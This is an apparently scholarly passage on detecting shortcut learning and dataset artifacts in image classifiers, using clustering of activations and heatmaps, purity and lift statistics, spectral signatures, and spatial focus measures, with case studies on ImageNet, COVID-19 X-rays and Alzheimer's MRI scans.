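The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for two equal halves and 0.0196 for a group that makes up 2% of the class. The small group therefore has to lie about 3.6 times as far from the rest as the two natural halves lie from each other before k-means splits it off instead of separating the halves. For a group that makes up 15% of the class, 1.4 times as far is enough.

Xiang and colleagues compared Activation Clustering with a method of their own, so they had some incentive to show it failing. But they chose generous thresholds for it, and the clean baselines alone rule out a universal cut-off. They also left out the retraining test as impractical because it needs two new networks per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

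### What changes when the labels are correct

Real horse images with a source tag lack much of what made the backdoor images stand out. Chen and colleagues attribute their success to poisoned images still resembling the class they came from. The network was trained to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs, so it separates them even if a few are mislabelled. Training doesn't require it to separate members of the same class. When 7s, 8s and 9s were merged into one class, the three digits lay much closer together than the poisoned images lay to any of them. Tagged and untagged horses also share a class, so they should lie close together too, at least if the network makes little use of the tag.

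The retraining test is the most reliable of the three tests for backdoors, but it detects wrong labels, so it should fail outright on Clever Hans artifacts, which are correctly labelled. Suppose we remove the tagged horses, train a new network on the remaining images, and show it the tagged ones. The new network will probably recognise most of them as horses. The ratio $l/p$ would then be high, and we would classify the cluster as legitimate.

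The remaining statistics are size and separation. To get more information from separation, Anders and colleagues used heatmaps instead of activations and replaced the silhouette score with one designed to rank a thousand classes.

### The class score τ

In the original SpRAy, a person checks each class's eigenvalues for a gap, which is manageable for 20 classes but not for 1,000. The extended version by Anders and colleagues automates this step by clustering the rows of the eigenvector table, as before, and then measuring how well the clusters separate.

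The measure compares two kinds of spread. Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the clusters, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $k$, and $\mu$ the mean of the whole class. The within-cluster scatter is

$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x \in c_k} (x - \mu_k)(x - \mu_k)^\top$$

and the between-cluster scatter is

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top.$$

Both are matrices, because the data can spread differently in different directions. Fisher discriminant analysis, a technique from 1936, searches for the directions in which the clusters lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. For a single direction $w$, it maximises

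$$R = \frac{w^\top S^{(b)} w}{w^\top S^{(w)} w}.$$

The numbers above vary in only one direction, so we can calculate $R$ by hand. For {1, 2, 3} and {8, 10}, the between-cluster scatter is 25.5 and the within-cluster scatter is 4, so $R$ is 25.5/4, or about 6.4. For the numbers 1 to 6 split in the middle, $R$ is 4.5/4, or about 1.1.

Because Anders and colleagues run the clustering with a range of cluster counts, they get a whole set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings. They compute $R$ for each one and take the average:

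$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C).$$

A class with a high $\tau$ contains groups of images whose heatmaps differ sharply from one group to another. This suggests that the network has more than one way of recognising the class, one of which may be a shortcut. A class can also have a high $\tau$ because it contains many near-copies of one photograph. Their heatmaps are almost identical, so they form a tight cluster that keeps the within-cluster scatter low.

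### How τ differs from a spectral signature

Tran, Li and Madry had proposed another score for backdoors in 2018, the spectral signature, and it is the score behind the grey-patch experiment described earlier. For the images of one class, let $a(x_i)$ be the activations of image $i$, $\hat{a}$ their average, and $v$ the direction in which the activations vary most. The outlier score of image $i$ is

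$$o_i = \big((a(x_i) - \hat{a}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. Each image has its own score, whereas $\tau$ is defined for a whole class. The score also doesn't use clusters, so it can only find an artifact that lies along the direction of greatest variation.

Suppose the activations for a class of aeroplane photographs have two dimensions. The first varies with the background, with a standard deviation of 10. The second hardly varies, except that a grey patch shifts an image by 3 units along it. If a quarter of the images have the patch, the patch adds a variance of only about 1.7, compared with 100 from the background. The direction $v$ then follows the background, and the patched images get ordinary scores. Fisher's method would pick the second dimension, provided that the clustering had already separated the patched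 images from the others. Anders and colleagues make a similar point when they describe Fisher's method as an extension of the spectral signature that uses labels.

An effect like this could explain why the score missed the grey patch on real aeroplanes, even though it detected the same patch perfectly when it was used as a backdoor. The networks in that experiment classified fewer than half of clean images correctly, so the size of the contrast may differ in more accurate networks.

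The perfect score for backdoors doesn't always hold in other experiments either. Xiang and colleagues gave the spectral-signature method the identity of the poisoned class and set it to remove 1,000 images, nearly twice as many as were poisoned. With the compact network, it removed between 16.5% and 98% of the backdoor images. The low end is about what removing 1,000 images at random would achieve.

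Anders and colleagues tested $\tau$ on coloured digits rather than the patched aeroplanes, so there is no direct comparison between the scores.

### Coloured digits

For each of the ten digits, the researchers made a version of MNIST in which 20% of the images of that digit had a distinctive colour and everything else stayed white. They trained one network on each version. To measure how much each network relied on the colour, they coloured every image in a validation set and counted the errors. A network that has learned to associate the colour with 3, for example, will classify most of these images as 3s. They then computed $\tau$ for the digit that was coloured in training, using two clusters.

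The score was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy fell from 98 to 99% on clean images to below 30% on coloured ones, so the high score correctly signalled a problem in five of the six cases. The network for the digit 1 was comparatively accurate on the coloured images despite its high score. This may be because a coloured digit has different values in the red, green and blue channels, so its heatmap can look different even if the colour hardly affects the answer.

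For the digit 8, $\tau$ was close to zero even though the network had a fairly strong tendency to call coloured digits an 8. The low scores for the digits 2 and 4 were correct, because the network had barely learned to use the colour for them.

This test is better than most because it checks the score against the network's behaviour and shows errors in both directions. It is also small. The artifact is a single uniform colour, and the researchers knew there would be two groups and asked for two clusters.

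### A thousand classes of photographs

Anders and colleagues next ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes by the $\tau$ of their heatmaps in VGG16. "Laptop" stood out because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures. To test the ranking, they looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random, and judged by eye which contained a likely artifact.

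Within the top 20, the classes with a likely artifact tended to have higher scores. Within the bottom 20 and the random 63, the ranking was essentially no better than chance. Anders and colleagues conclude that a large $\tau$ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but that a small $\tau$ does not rule it out.

The second half of that conclusion is safer than the first. The 63 random classes are the experiment's closest match to ImageNet as a whole, and the score did not help there. The researchers attribute this to how few artifacts they found in those classes, and having few positive cases certainly makes the measurement noisy. But then the case for $\tau$ depends on 20 classes, which the researchers judged themselves, using what they call their subjective understanding of the images, after proposing the score. $\tau$ still seems a reasonable way to choose which classes to inspect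 first.

The clusters in those classes varied in how well separated they were. A group of garbage truck images with the same watermark lay far from the other truck images. In the class "stole", a group of images showing the garment on mannequins was less clearly separated. Much of the relevance in these images was on the mannequin's head.

### The artifact that came third

A class score doesn't identify the cluster responsible. To find it, Anders and colleagues split a class into 32 clusters and recalculated $\tau$ 32 times, leaving out a different cluster each time. The cluster whose removal lowers $\tau$ the most contributes the most to the separation.

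For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the top cluster was the likely artifact already described. For "swimming trunks", the cluster of bare male torsos ranked third. The two clusters ranked above it each contained valid pictures of swimming trunks that looked much alike.

Third of 32 is a good result for a person inspecting the clusters, who has to check only two others first, but an automatic procedure that removes the most separated cluster would delete good training images and keep the shortcut. Anders and colleagues use this example to argue that the score only identifies candidates and that a human still has to make the final decision. A more precise score would not remove that need, because what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose of the task.

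If complex artifacts like the torsos do separate best in deeper layers, then ranking classes by their input heatmaps, as was done for ImageNet, probably favours simple artifacts such as borders and watermarks. Comparing scores across both layers and classes is not straightforward either, because the absolute size of $\tau$ may differ between classes, as Anders and colleagues caution.

The best layer for finding an artifact may not be the best for removing it. Suppressing the laptop-lid artifact by altering the activations inside the network worked better at layer 4 than at layer 10, even though the lid had separated best at the input.

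### When most of the class carries the artifact

All these methods are easiest to use when the artifact appears in a minority of the images. For backdoors, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the adversary cannot poison more than half of a class. That limit does not apply to artifacts from data collection. If one website supplied nearly all the pictures of a class, nearly all of them may have its watermark.

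If 98% of the images in a class carry a watermark and the network's activations fully separate them from the rest, the smaller cluster contains the images without the watermark. The relative-size test flags this cluster, and a user who follows the usual advice and removes the flagged images deletes the only examples from which a network could learn the class without the watermark.

The spectral signature also wrongly singles out the clean images. Suppose 98% of the class has the watermark, the watermark shifts the activations by a distance $d$, and nothing else varies. The class average then lies $0.02d$ from the watermarked images and $0.98d$ from the clean ones, so the clean images get outlier scores $(0.98/0.02)^2 = 2{,}401$ times as high as the watermarked ones.

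The silhouette score and $\tau$ are more neutral, because they stay the same whichever cluster we call the suspect. They can therefore still show that the class divides into two groups, as long as the clustering finds the split, which is as hard when 2% of the images are clean as when 2% are watermarked. Someone could still wrongly assume that the smaller cluster must be the problem, but looking at images from both clusters is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

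Something close to this happened in the "carton" class, where Dreyer and colleagues found the watermark in the network's typical way of recognising a carton and the cats among the outliers. The jigsaw puzzle class reported by Anders and colleagues may be another example. They treat the puzzles' cutting pattern as an artifact, and the network's accuracy collapsed when they added it to all the validation images. One could object that this pattern is what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, since for many images in the class it is the only defining feature. The more of a class a feature covers, the harder it is to say whether that feature is an artifact.

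If every image in the class has the watermark, clustering can't split the class by it. The watermark shifts all the activations by about the same amount, so the distances between images stay about the same. K-means will still return two clusters, but they will reflect something else, such as the background. Including other classes doesn't show whether the network uses the watermark either. If none of them has it, dividing the data by watermark is the same as dividing it by label, and any network that classifies well will show that division.

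An ordinary heatmap, however, is most useful when the artifact, such as a watermark, is on every image of the class. If the network relies on the artifact, the first heatmap anyone opens should already show relevance on it.

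## What does it mean when a cluster's examples share a label, a source or an error?

A cluster's size and separation depend only on where its examples lie. But examples usually also come with a class label, often with the name of the hospital or website that supplied them, and, once the model has run, with a record of whether its answer was right. If the examples in a cluster match on one of these more than the rest of the data does, we have a clue about what they have in common.

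### Purity, lift and entropy

The *label purity* of a cluster is the share of its examples that carry its most common label. If $n_k$ examples are in cluster $k$ and $n_{kc}$ of them have label $c$, then

$$\text{purity}_k = \max_c \frac{n_{kc}}{n_k}.$$

The purity of a whole clustering is the average purity of its clusters, weighted by size. It equals the accuracy we would get by giving every example the most common label in its cluster.

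Label purity is only informative when several classes are clustered together. SpRAy and Activation Clustering treat each class separately, so a cluster of horse images has a purity of 1 simply because no other class was included. Pooling the classes fixes this for activations, but not entirely for heatmaps. A heatmap computed for an image's own label already contains information about that label, which may be part of the reason the clusters are pure.

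Even with several classes, high purity means little if one class dominates the data. *Lift* divides a label's share of the cluster by its share of the whole data set:

$$\text{lift}_k(c) = \frac{n_{kc}/n_k}{n_c/n}.$$

Suppose 90% of a collection of skin images are benign and 10% are melanomas. A cluster that is 90% benign has a purity of 0.9 but a lift of 1, so its mix of labels is no different from a random sample's. A cluster that is 60% benign and 40% melanoma has a lower purity, but melanomas are four times as common in it as in the whole collection, which is a lift of 4. Lift is worth computing for every label, since the most common one may be the least interesting.

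*Label entropy* takes all the labels into account at once. If $p_c$ is the share of label $c$ in the cluster, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

which is 0 for a pure cluster and grows as the labels become more mixed. For example, a cluster of half horses and half sheep has an entropy of 1 bit. If the other half is spread evenly over ten classes instead, the entropy is 2.66 bits. Both clusters have a purity of 0.5, but the first suggests something that horse and sheep pictures share, which could be a meadow or a watermark.

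### How pure is a random cluster?

The examples in a small cluster can all share a label by chance. With two equally common classes, five examples drawn at random all have the same label with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%. For thirty examples, the probability is about two in a billion.

| Examples in a random cluster | Chance that all share one label | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
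| 2 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.62 |
| 30 | about 2 in a billion | 0.57 |

When classes are unequal in size, a cluster's examples are more likely to share a label by chance. If 90% of the images are benign, five random images are all benign 59% of the time, and thirty are all benign 4% of the time.

Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters. Splitting a cluster can never lower the overall purity, because each part gets its own most common label. When every example is in its own cluster, purity is 1 whatever the labels are. Two clusterings with different numbers of clusters are therefore hard to compare by purity alone.

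To get a baseline for purity, we keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the labels among the examples, recompute the purity, and repeat this many times. The actual purity is notable only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled values. If we pick out the purest cluster, we should compare it with the purest cluster in each shuffle, because some clusters will be pure by chance. With two equally common labels, about twelve of 200 random clusters of five will be perfectly pure.

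Shuffling the labels assumes the examples are independent. Ten renderings of one laptop from the same angle will fall in the same cluster and have the same label, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. It is better then to shuffle the labels of related examples together, as a group.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, use a correction that builds the shuffled baseline into the score. They look for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic, where a header field may reveal which application sent a packet for reasons that hold only in one data set. Mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much a field $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the label $Y$, but it is inflated for fields with many distinct values, much as purity is inflated by many clusters. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the value expected after random shuffling:

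$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}.$$

If $X$ is the number of the cluster that an example belongs to, the same formula gives a chance-corrected score for a clustering.

Wang and colleagues argue that a feature must depend on the label to serve as a shortcut, although this dependence is not sufficient. They then expect shortcuts to appear among the features with the highest scores. This doesn't follow, because a score for the whole data set can miss a rare artifact that is obvious in a single cluster. For example, if a data set has 20 equally common classes and a source tag appears on a fifth of the horse pictures and nowhere else, knowing whether a picture has the tag gives on average only 0.045 of the 4.3 bits needed to determine its label. Yet a cluster made up of the tagged pictures would have a purity of 1 and a lift of 20.

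### Pure clusters without artifacts, and artifacts without pure clusters

If a cluster is purer than chance, its examples probably share a feature that correlates with the label. Often this feature is the object the model was meant to recognise. Training pushes a network to separate the classes, so most clusters in the last layers of an accurate network should be pure, with or without a shortcut. A cluster of waterbirds would be equally pure whether it reflected the birds' feet or the water behind them.

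Several classes can also share an artifact, and its cluster is then impure. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found something like this in ImageNet's 16 fish classes. They fed the activations of models trained without labels for the task into a simple fish classifier. In these models, pictures containing people lay close together. People appear most often with six of the fish, such as tench and sturgeon, probably because anglers like to be photographed with their catch. A cluster of such pictures spread evenly over the six classes would have a purity of only 0.17.

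A person's presence still helps a classifier because it makes the other ten classes less likely. Kauffmann and colleagues selected the test pictures with people in them and reweighted the classes so that people no longer indicated particular fish. The accuracy of the classifier built on the BarlowTwins model fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. In more than 70% of its errors, it predicted one of the six fish, compared with 55% for a standard supervised network.

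Someone who inspected only the purest clusters would have missed this. Entropy is a better measure here, because six equally common classes give 2.6 bits, well below the 4 bits for all sixteen. If all sixteen classes were equally common in the data, each of the six would have a lift of 2.7.

### The topic floor

Purity can also give a rough estimate of how much an artifact could help a classifier. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) applied purity to *translationese*, the subtle linguistic traces that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language. The data were 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half originally German and half translated from Spanish. Earlier work had shown that BERT, a neural language model, told the two apart partly by using place names, since translations from Spanish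 mention Spain more often.

Place names are a known artifact, but Borah and colleagues wanted to know how much other differences in topic might help a classifier. They grouped the paragraphs by topic using two methods, neither of which used the labels. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a mixture of words, and the user chooses the number of topics. BERTopic clusters numerical representations of the paragraphs and sets the number of topics automatically, in this case 207. They assigned each paragraph to its most probable topic and measured how well the topics matched the labels. Their measure, which they derived from first principles, is the same as label purity.

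The purity was between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the method and the number of topics. BERTopic scored highest, and LDA came close with 10, 20 or 30 topics. Borah and colleagues suggest replacing the usual baseline of 0.5, the accuracy of guessing, with a "topic floor" of 0.62. A classifier that scores below this may have learned nothing about translation.

Chance probably explains little of the result. If we assigned the paragraphs at random to 207 topics of equal size, the average purity would be about 0.53, and with 10 to 30 topics it would be about 0.51. The LDA scores also peaked at 30 topics or fewer, although chance purity keeps rising up to 500 topics, the largest number tested. But paragraphs from the same speech presumably tend to share both a topic and a label, so a stricter baseline would shuffle whole speeches.

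The figure of 0.62 may not be the upper bound on topic's contribution that Borah and colleagues describe. They have good reason to think it might be too high, since some topics may reflect real signs of translation, such as certain verb forms. But it could also be too low, because assigning each paragraph to a single topic discards the rest of its topic mixture, and a classifier could combine several weak hints about the topic. A better topic model might also find groups that match the labels more closely.

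The floor also doesn't show that a classifier uses topic. Borah and colleagues found that BERT can learn to predict the topics, with an accuracy of 0.83 for two topics and 0.57 for BERTopic's 207. This makes it plausible that BERT would pick up on topic, but they state that it isn't proof.

Two further experiments suggest that topic was a small part of BERT's success. In the first, the researchers automatically replaced the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags in training, testing or both. BERT's accuracy fell only from 0.92 to between 0.89 and 0.90. However, the tool they used to find names had a recall of only 0.42 on a hand-labelled sample, so many names stayed in, and removing them all may have a larger effect. In the second, they replaced every word with its part of speech, which removes nearly everything about the topic. A smaller version of BERT still reached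 0.78, well above the floor.

Topic and grammar can both indicate the right answer for the same paragraph, so what each could achieve alone does not add up to the total. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 0.62 from 0.92 and attribute only the remainder to translationese.

### Clusters that follow the data source

Medical data sets often combine images from several hospitals or collections. If a disease is more common in one of them, the source becomes an artifact. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers had few X-rays of infected patients. The team combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the pandemic, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub. Of the GitHub images, 342 showed COVID-19 and 193 did not.

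Kauffmann and colleagues fed the images to PubMedCLIP, a *foundation model*, meaning a general model whose activations others can use for their own tasks. In a t-SNE plot of these activations, the clusters predicted the source of an image better than whether the patient had COVID-19. The COVID-19 images gathered in certain places but overlapped heavily with the negative images from GitHub. The plot is weak evidence for the exact shape of the clusters, for the reasons given earlier, and they do not rely on it alone.

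Label purity would be misleading for such data. If the clusters followed the source exactly, the NIH cluster would be purely negative, the GitHub cluster would be 64% positive, and the overall purity would be 0.94. Someone who didn't know the sources might conclude that the model separates positive from negative cases quite well. To detect the split by source, we can apply the purity formula to the source instead of the label, which gives 1 here.

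The same division appeared in the errors of a simple classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's activations:

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH | 100% | 0% |

(Balanced accuracy gives the positive and negative classes equal weight. The false positive rate is the share of negative images that the classifier calls positive.)

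The 40% error rate comes from only 25 negative GitHub images, or about ten errors, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 23 to 59%. Still, the classifier got none of the 45 negative NIH images wrong, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

We can also work out a floor for the source, like the topic floor. A rule that labels every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would get all 70 positive test images and 45 of the 70 negative ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 82%, not far below the classifier's 88.6%. But the rule would get every negative GitHub image wrong, and the classifier got about 60% of them right, so the classifier must have used something besides the source.

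Kauffmann and colleagues trace the errors to annotations on the images. Using an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar, they found that much of the similarity between COVID-19 images came from text-like markings. The NIH images have their own markings in the upper right corner, which the classifier used as evidence against COVID-19. Negative GitHub images lack these markings, so the classifier often misclassified them as COVID-19.

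The pattern in the errors was detectable because the GitHub collection also contained negative images. In many early COVID-19 data sets, no source contained both positive and negative images. Imaging Technology News quotes Joseph Janizek, one of the leaders of a University of Washington study of COVID-19 models, on "worst-case confounding", where all the positive cases come from one data set and all the negative cases from another. Source and label then divide the data identically, so every cluster's source purity equals its label purity, and no cluster statistic can distinguish grouping by source from grouping by label.

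Measuring source purity also requires a record of where each image came from. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that colouring a plot by source can confirm the importance of an artifact someone has already identified but can't reveal a new one.

### Clusters with unusual error rates

A model that relies on an artifact tends to be right when the artifact agrees with the label and wrong when it doesn't. For example, a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water will often fail on landbirds photographed at a lake. If an algorithm groups these pictures together, the cluster will have a high error rate even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

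High error rates therefore point to the exceptions. The pictures where the shortcut works, like the horses with a source tag, would have an unusually low error rate. If the data contain no exceptions, the errors may not reveal the shortcut. A cluster might also have many errors for other reasons, for example because its pictures are blurred, its labels are wrong or its examples belong to a rare type that is hard to recognise.

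A small cluster can have a high error rate by chance, just as it can have high purity by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images. If we divide 2,000 images at random into 100 clusters of 20, about four of the clusters will have an error rate of 25% or more. The simplest remedy is to measure a suspicious cluster's error rate again on new images.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that clusters a trained model's activations within each class. It then trains a new model to do well on the cluster with the highest loss, a measure of error. GEORGE relies on the hidden subgroups already being separate in the activations, so it has the same difficulty as other activation-based methods if the network represents tagged and untagged horses alike.

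Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks for groups of images that are similar in appearance and that the model treats similarly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes a version of it in detail. An outside model such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, first turns each image into a list of numbers $z_i$. The method combines this with the audited model's predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and fits a mixture of clusters $S_j$, in which a good fit makes the following sum large:

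$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much the predictions influence the clusters. When $\gamma$ is zero, the clusters depend only on appearance. The original Domino also uses the true labels. The 2025 version leaves them out so that it can assign unlabelled images to clusters after a model is in use.

Including both labels and predictions makes it easier for Domino to find groups of errors, but the errors in a group may have nothing else in common. If labels and predictions have enough weight, Domino could put all the melanomas that the model classified as benign into one cluster, which would have an error rate of 100% by construction.

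Domino also relies on the outside model representing the artifact. Using an outside model often helps, since the audited model may have no separate cluster for the artifact. But Kauffmann and colleagues found that pictures with a small text logo form distinct clusters in CLIP and not in two other general models, so the choice of outside model can determine which artifacts Domino can find.

Wang and colleagues describe SPARE as clustering examples early in training. The idea is that a network learns easy features first, so examples with a shortcut should separate from the others before the network has learned the intended features. SPARE therefore depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than those features. This is common, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites evidence that models can also come to rely on spurious features that are not inherently easier.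 SPARE also requires access to the training process, which an outside auditor may not have.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) accepts that methods like GEORGE and Domino find real differences within medical data, but warns that the resulting groups may mean little to a clinician. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a group with many errors may not show whether its failures come from one shortcut, several shortcuts or a lack of useful evidence in the image. Both criticisms concern what the methods are designed to deliver, so testing GEORGE, Domino and SPARE on the same planted artifacts would better show which of them works best.

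Achara and colleagues propose to cluster maps that show where a model's evidence resembles that of a second model trained to predict a suspected artifact, such as the background or the hospital. Users have to know the suspected artifact in advance, and the paper suggests first finding candidates with a method like Domino. The researchers tested the approach on five image data sets after deliberately creating strong correlations in the training data. In the face data set, 90% of the blond people in training were women. The model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images in one cluster of the test data. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed blond people, so most showed blond men, who were exceptions to the correlation.

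Those ten images are only an illustration, because the researchers chose to show the groups with the highest error rates. In a fairer test, they measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to predict errors in the other half. The 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the data set and the type of network, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

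The selection was not very repeatable, however. When Achara and colleagues retrained the models, only 26 to 53% of the selected images were the same from one set of models to another, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The error rates were also a poor guide to whether the groups had captured a shortcut. The researchers made a second set of maps from the places where the models' evidence disagreed, which they say do not support the presence of a shortcut. Yet groups based on these maps captured more of the errors than the original groups did in seven of the ten combinations of data set and network.

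## When does a narrow or fixed focus in the image point to an artifact?

A source tag sits near the same corner across pictures, while the horse may stand anywhere. This suggests looking for clusters where each map highlights a small area, or where all the maps highlight the same area. Measuring either property doesn't require class labels, but someone still has to check what that area contains.

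### Measuring focus in a single map

*Spatial focus* is how narrowly a map is concentrated within one image. To compute it, divide the map into $n$ cells, add up the absolute scores in each cell, and divide by the total. The cells then have shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to one, and

$$\text{focus} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}.$$

The numerator is the entropy of the shares, a quantity that *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses to measure how complex an explanation is. The denominator is the largest value this entropy can have. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, describes the same normalisation for attention weights.

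On a 7 × 7 grid, the maximum entropy is ln 49, or 3.89. A map with all its weight on one cell has an entropy of 0 and a focus of 1. If the weight is spread evenly over four cells, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and the focus is 1 − 1.39/3.89, or 0.64. A uniform map has a focus of 0.

The score depends on the grid. A tag that exactly fills one cell of a 7 × 7 grid fills four cells of a 14 × 14 grid, where its focus is 0.74, and sixteen cells of a 28 × 28 grid, where it is 0.58. We can therefore only compare scores from maps that use the same grid.

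Focus also doesn't depend on where the cells are, so shuffling the cells of a map would not change its focus. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about concentration measures in general, noting that a map concentrated on the object and a map concentrated on a few noise pixels can have similar scores. The paper also found that different concentration measures disagree, so the choice of formula matters.

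A narrowly focused map isn't necessarily accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example from remote sensing in which the class was forest. One map spread its weight widely, as it should for a forest, and had a sparseness score of 0.08. Another was compact but misleading, and scored 0.47.

### Measuring agreement across a cluster

*Spatial consistency* is how far the maps of a cluster's images point to the same place. One simple way to measure it is to take two maps with shares $p_i$ and $q_i$, compute their overlap

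$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i),$$

and average this over all pairs of maps in the cluster. Identical maps have an overlap of 1, and maps with no cell in common have an overlap of 0.

It may seem easier to average the maps and look at the result, but this can hide an artifact that moves. The following made-up clusters are large and use a 7 × 7 grid:

| What the maps highlight | Average focus of the single maps | Focus of the average map | Consistency |
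|---|---|---|---|
| A tag that is always in the same cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A tag in any of the four corners | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| A tag in any cell | 1 | about 0 | 0.02 |
| A colour cast over the whole picture | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third cluster, every map is sharply focused on the tag, but the average map is blank. Computing the focus of each map before averaging the scores solves this problem. Consistency is hard to interpret on its own because flat maps, like those in the last row, are perfectly consistent without focusing on anything.

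The value of consistency as evidence also depends on how the cluster was made. SpRAy groups heatmaps that have their relevance in the same cells, so its clusters tend to be consistent by construction, and high consistency adds little evidence of an artifact. SpRAy would probably split up an artifact that moves between images, as it did with the source tag on the horse pictures. It compares heatmaps cell by cell, so a tag that shifts by one cell is as far from its old position as a tag in the opposite corner. Consistency is more informative for clusters formed without regard to position, such as those that PCX builds from the relevance of concepts.

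### Activation maps and attribution maps

We can compute both statistics for *activation maps* and attribution maps, which look alike but mean different things. Each channel of a convolutional layer responds to some pattern and computes one activation for each location. An activation map displays these activations as an image, showing where the pattern is present, whereas an attribution map estimates which parts of the input image the network used to produce its output.

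Suppose one channel responds to printed text and has an activation of 5 in the corner with the source tag. Another responds to manes and has an activation of 2 at the horse's head. If the weights for the "horse" output are 0 for the text channel and 3 for the mane channel, their contributions are 0 and 6. The strongest activation is in the corner, but all the evidence for "horse" comes from the head.

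A narrow activation map is therefore evidence only that the network represents something at that spot, not that it uses it to make predictions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies where this distinction mattered. One found that clinical models often encode attributes such as age or sex, but that this does not always drive unfair predictions. The other, on synthetic brain scans, found that the network encoded some signals it did not use for the main task. This makes attribution maps the better choice for finding shortcuts.

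### Brain scans with and without the skull

Brain scans suit spatial indicators because software can warp every brain onto a standard template, so each cell of the map covers roughly the same anatomy in everyone.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. The scans came from ADNI, a widely used research collection. They trained the same small network on different versions of the scans, up to 30 times per version, and kept each person's scans in the same part of the data. Average accuracy was 71% on scans that included the skull and 82% on scans from which software had removed it, a common step known as skull-stripping.

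Tinauer and colleagues also turned the scans into pure black and white to find out what the networks used. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the shape of the brain. Networks trained on these images with the skull removed reached 78 to 82%, depending on the threshold between black and white. Most of the relevance in the heatmaps lay along the tissue boundary. They conclude that skull-stripping creates a sharp outline, which the network uses as a shortcut.

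The experiment shows that shape is enough to reach this accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the network trained on ordinary stripped scans ignores texture, because new networks were trained on the black-and-white images. The two kinds of network produced similar but far from identical heatmaps, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.58.

One could also object to calling the outline an artifact, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and clinicians already use brain volume as a marker. The researchers wanted a network that also picks up changes in the tissue itself. Relying on volume is a shortcut by that standard, though a clinic that only wants a correct diagnosis might disagree.

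The results on 759 scans from the researchers' own studies are better evidence of a problem. The accuracy of the network for stripped scans fell from 82% to 73%, while the network for scans with the skull stayed about the same, at 72%, so skull-stripping had almost no advantage left. The researchers found that stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in their own data relative to ADNI, which may explain part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because two of the black-and-white networks that kept the skull also fell to about 52%.

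The team then clustered the heatmaps with SpRAy. The clusters matched the split between patients and healthy people for only one of the eight versions, a black-and-white one that kept the skull. In one of its clusters, the mean heatmap highlighted the left insular cortex, a fold deep in the side of the brain. A similar cluster also had relevance on the skull, which the researchers call an unexpected strategy for recognising Alzheimer's disease. An anatomist would question the second cluster but not the first, for reasons that measures of focus and consistency don't capture.

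Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, repeated the analysis with another kind of scan, which mainly reflects the amount of iron in grey matter. They had 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 healthy people. A network trained on whole scans was 64% accurate, and one trained on stripped scans was 77% accurate. A third network, trained on whole scans but also rewarded during training for placing relevance inside the brain, was 76% accurate.

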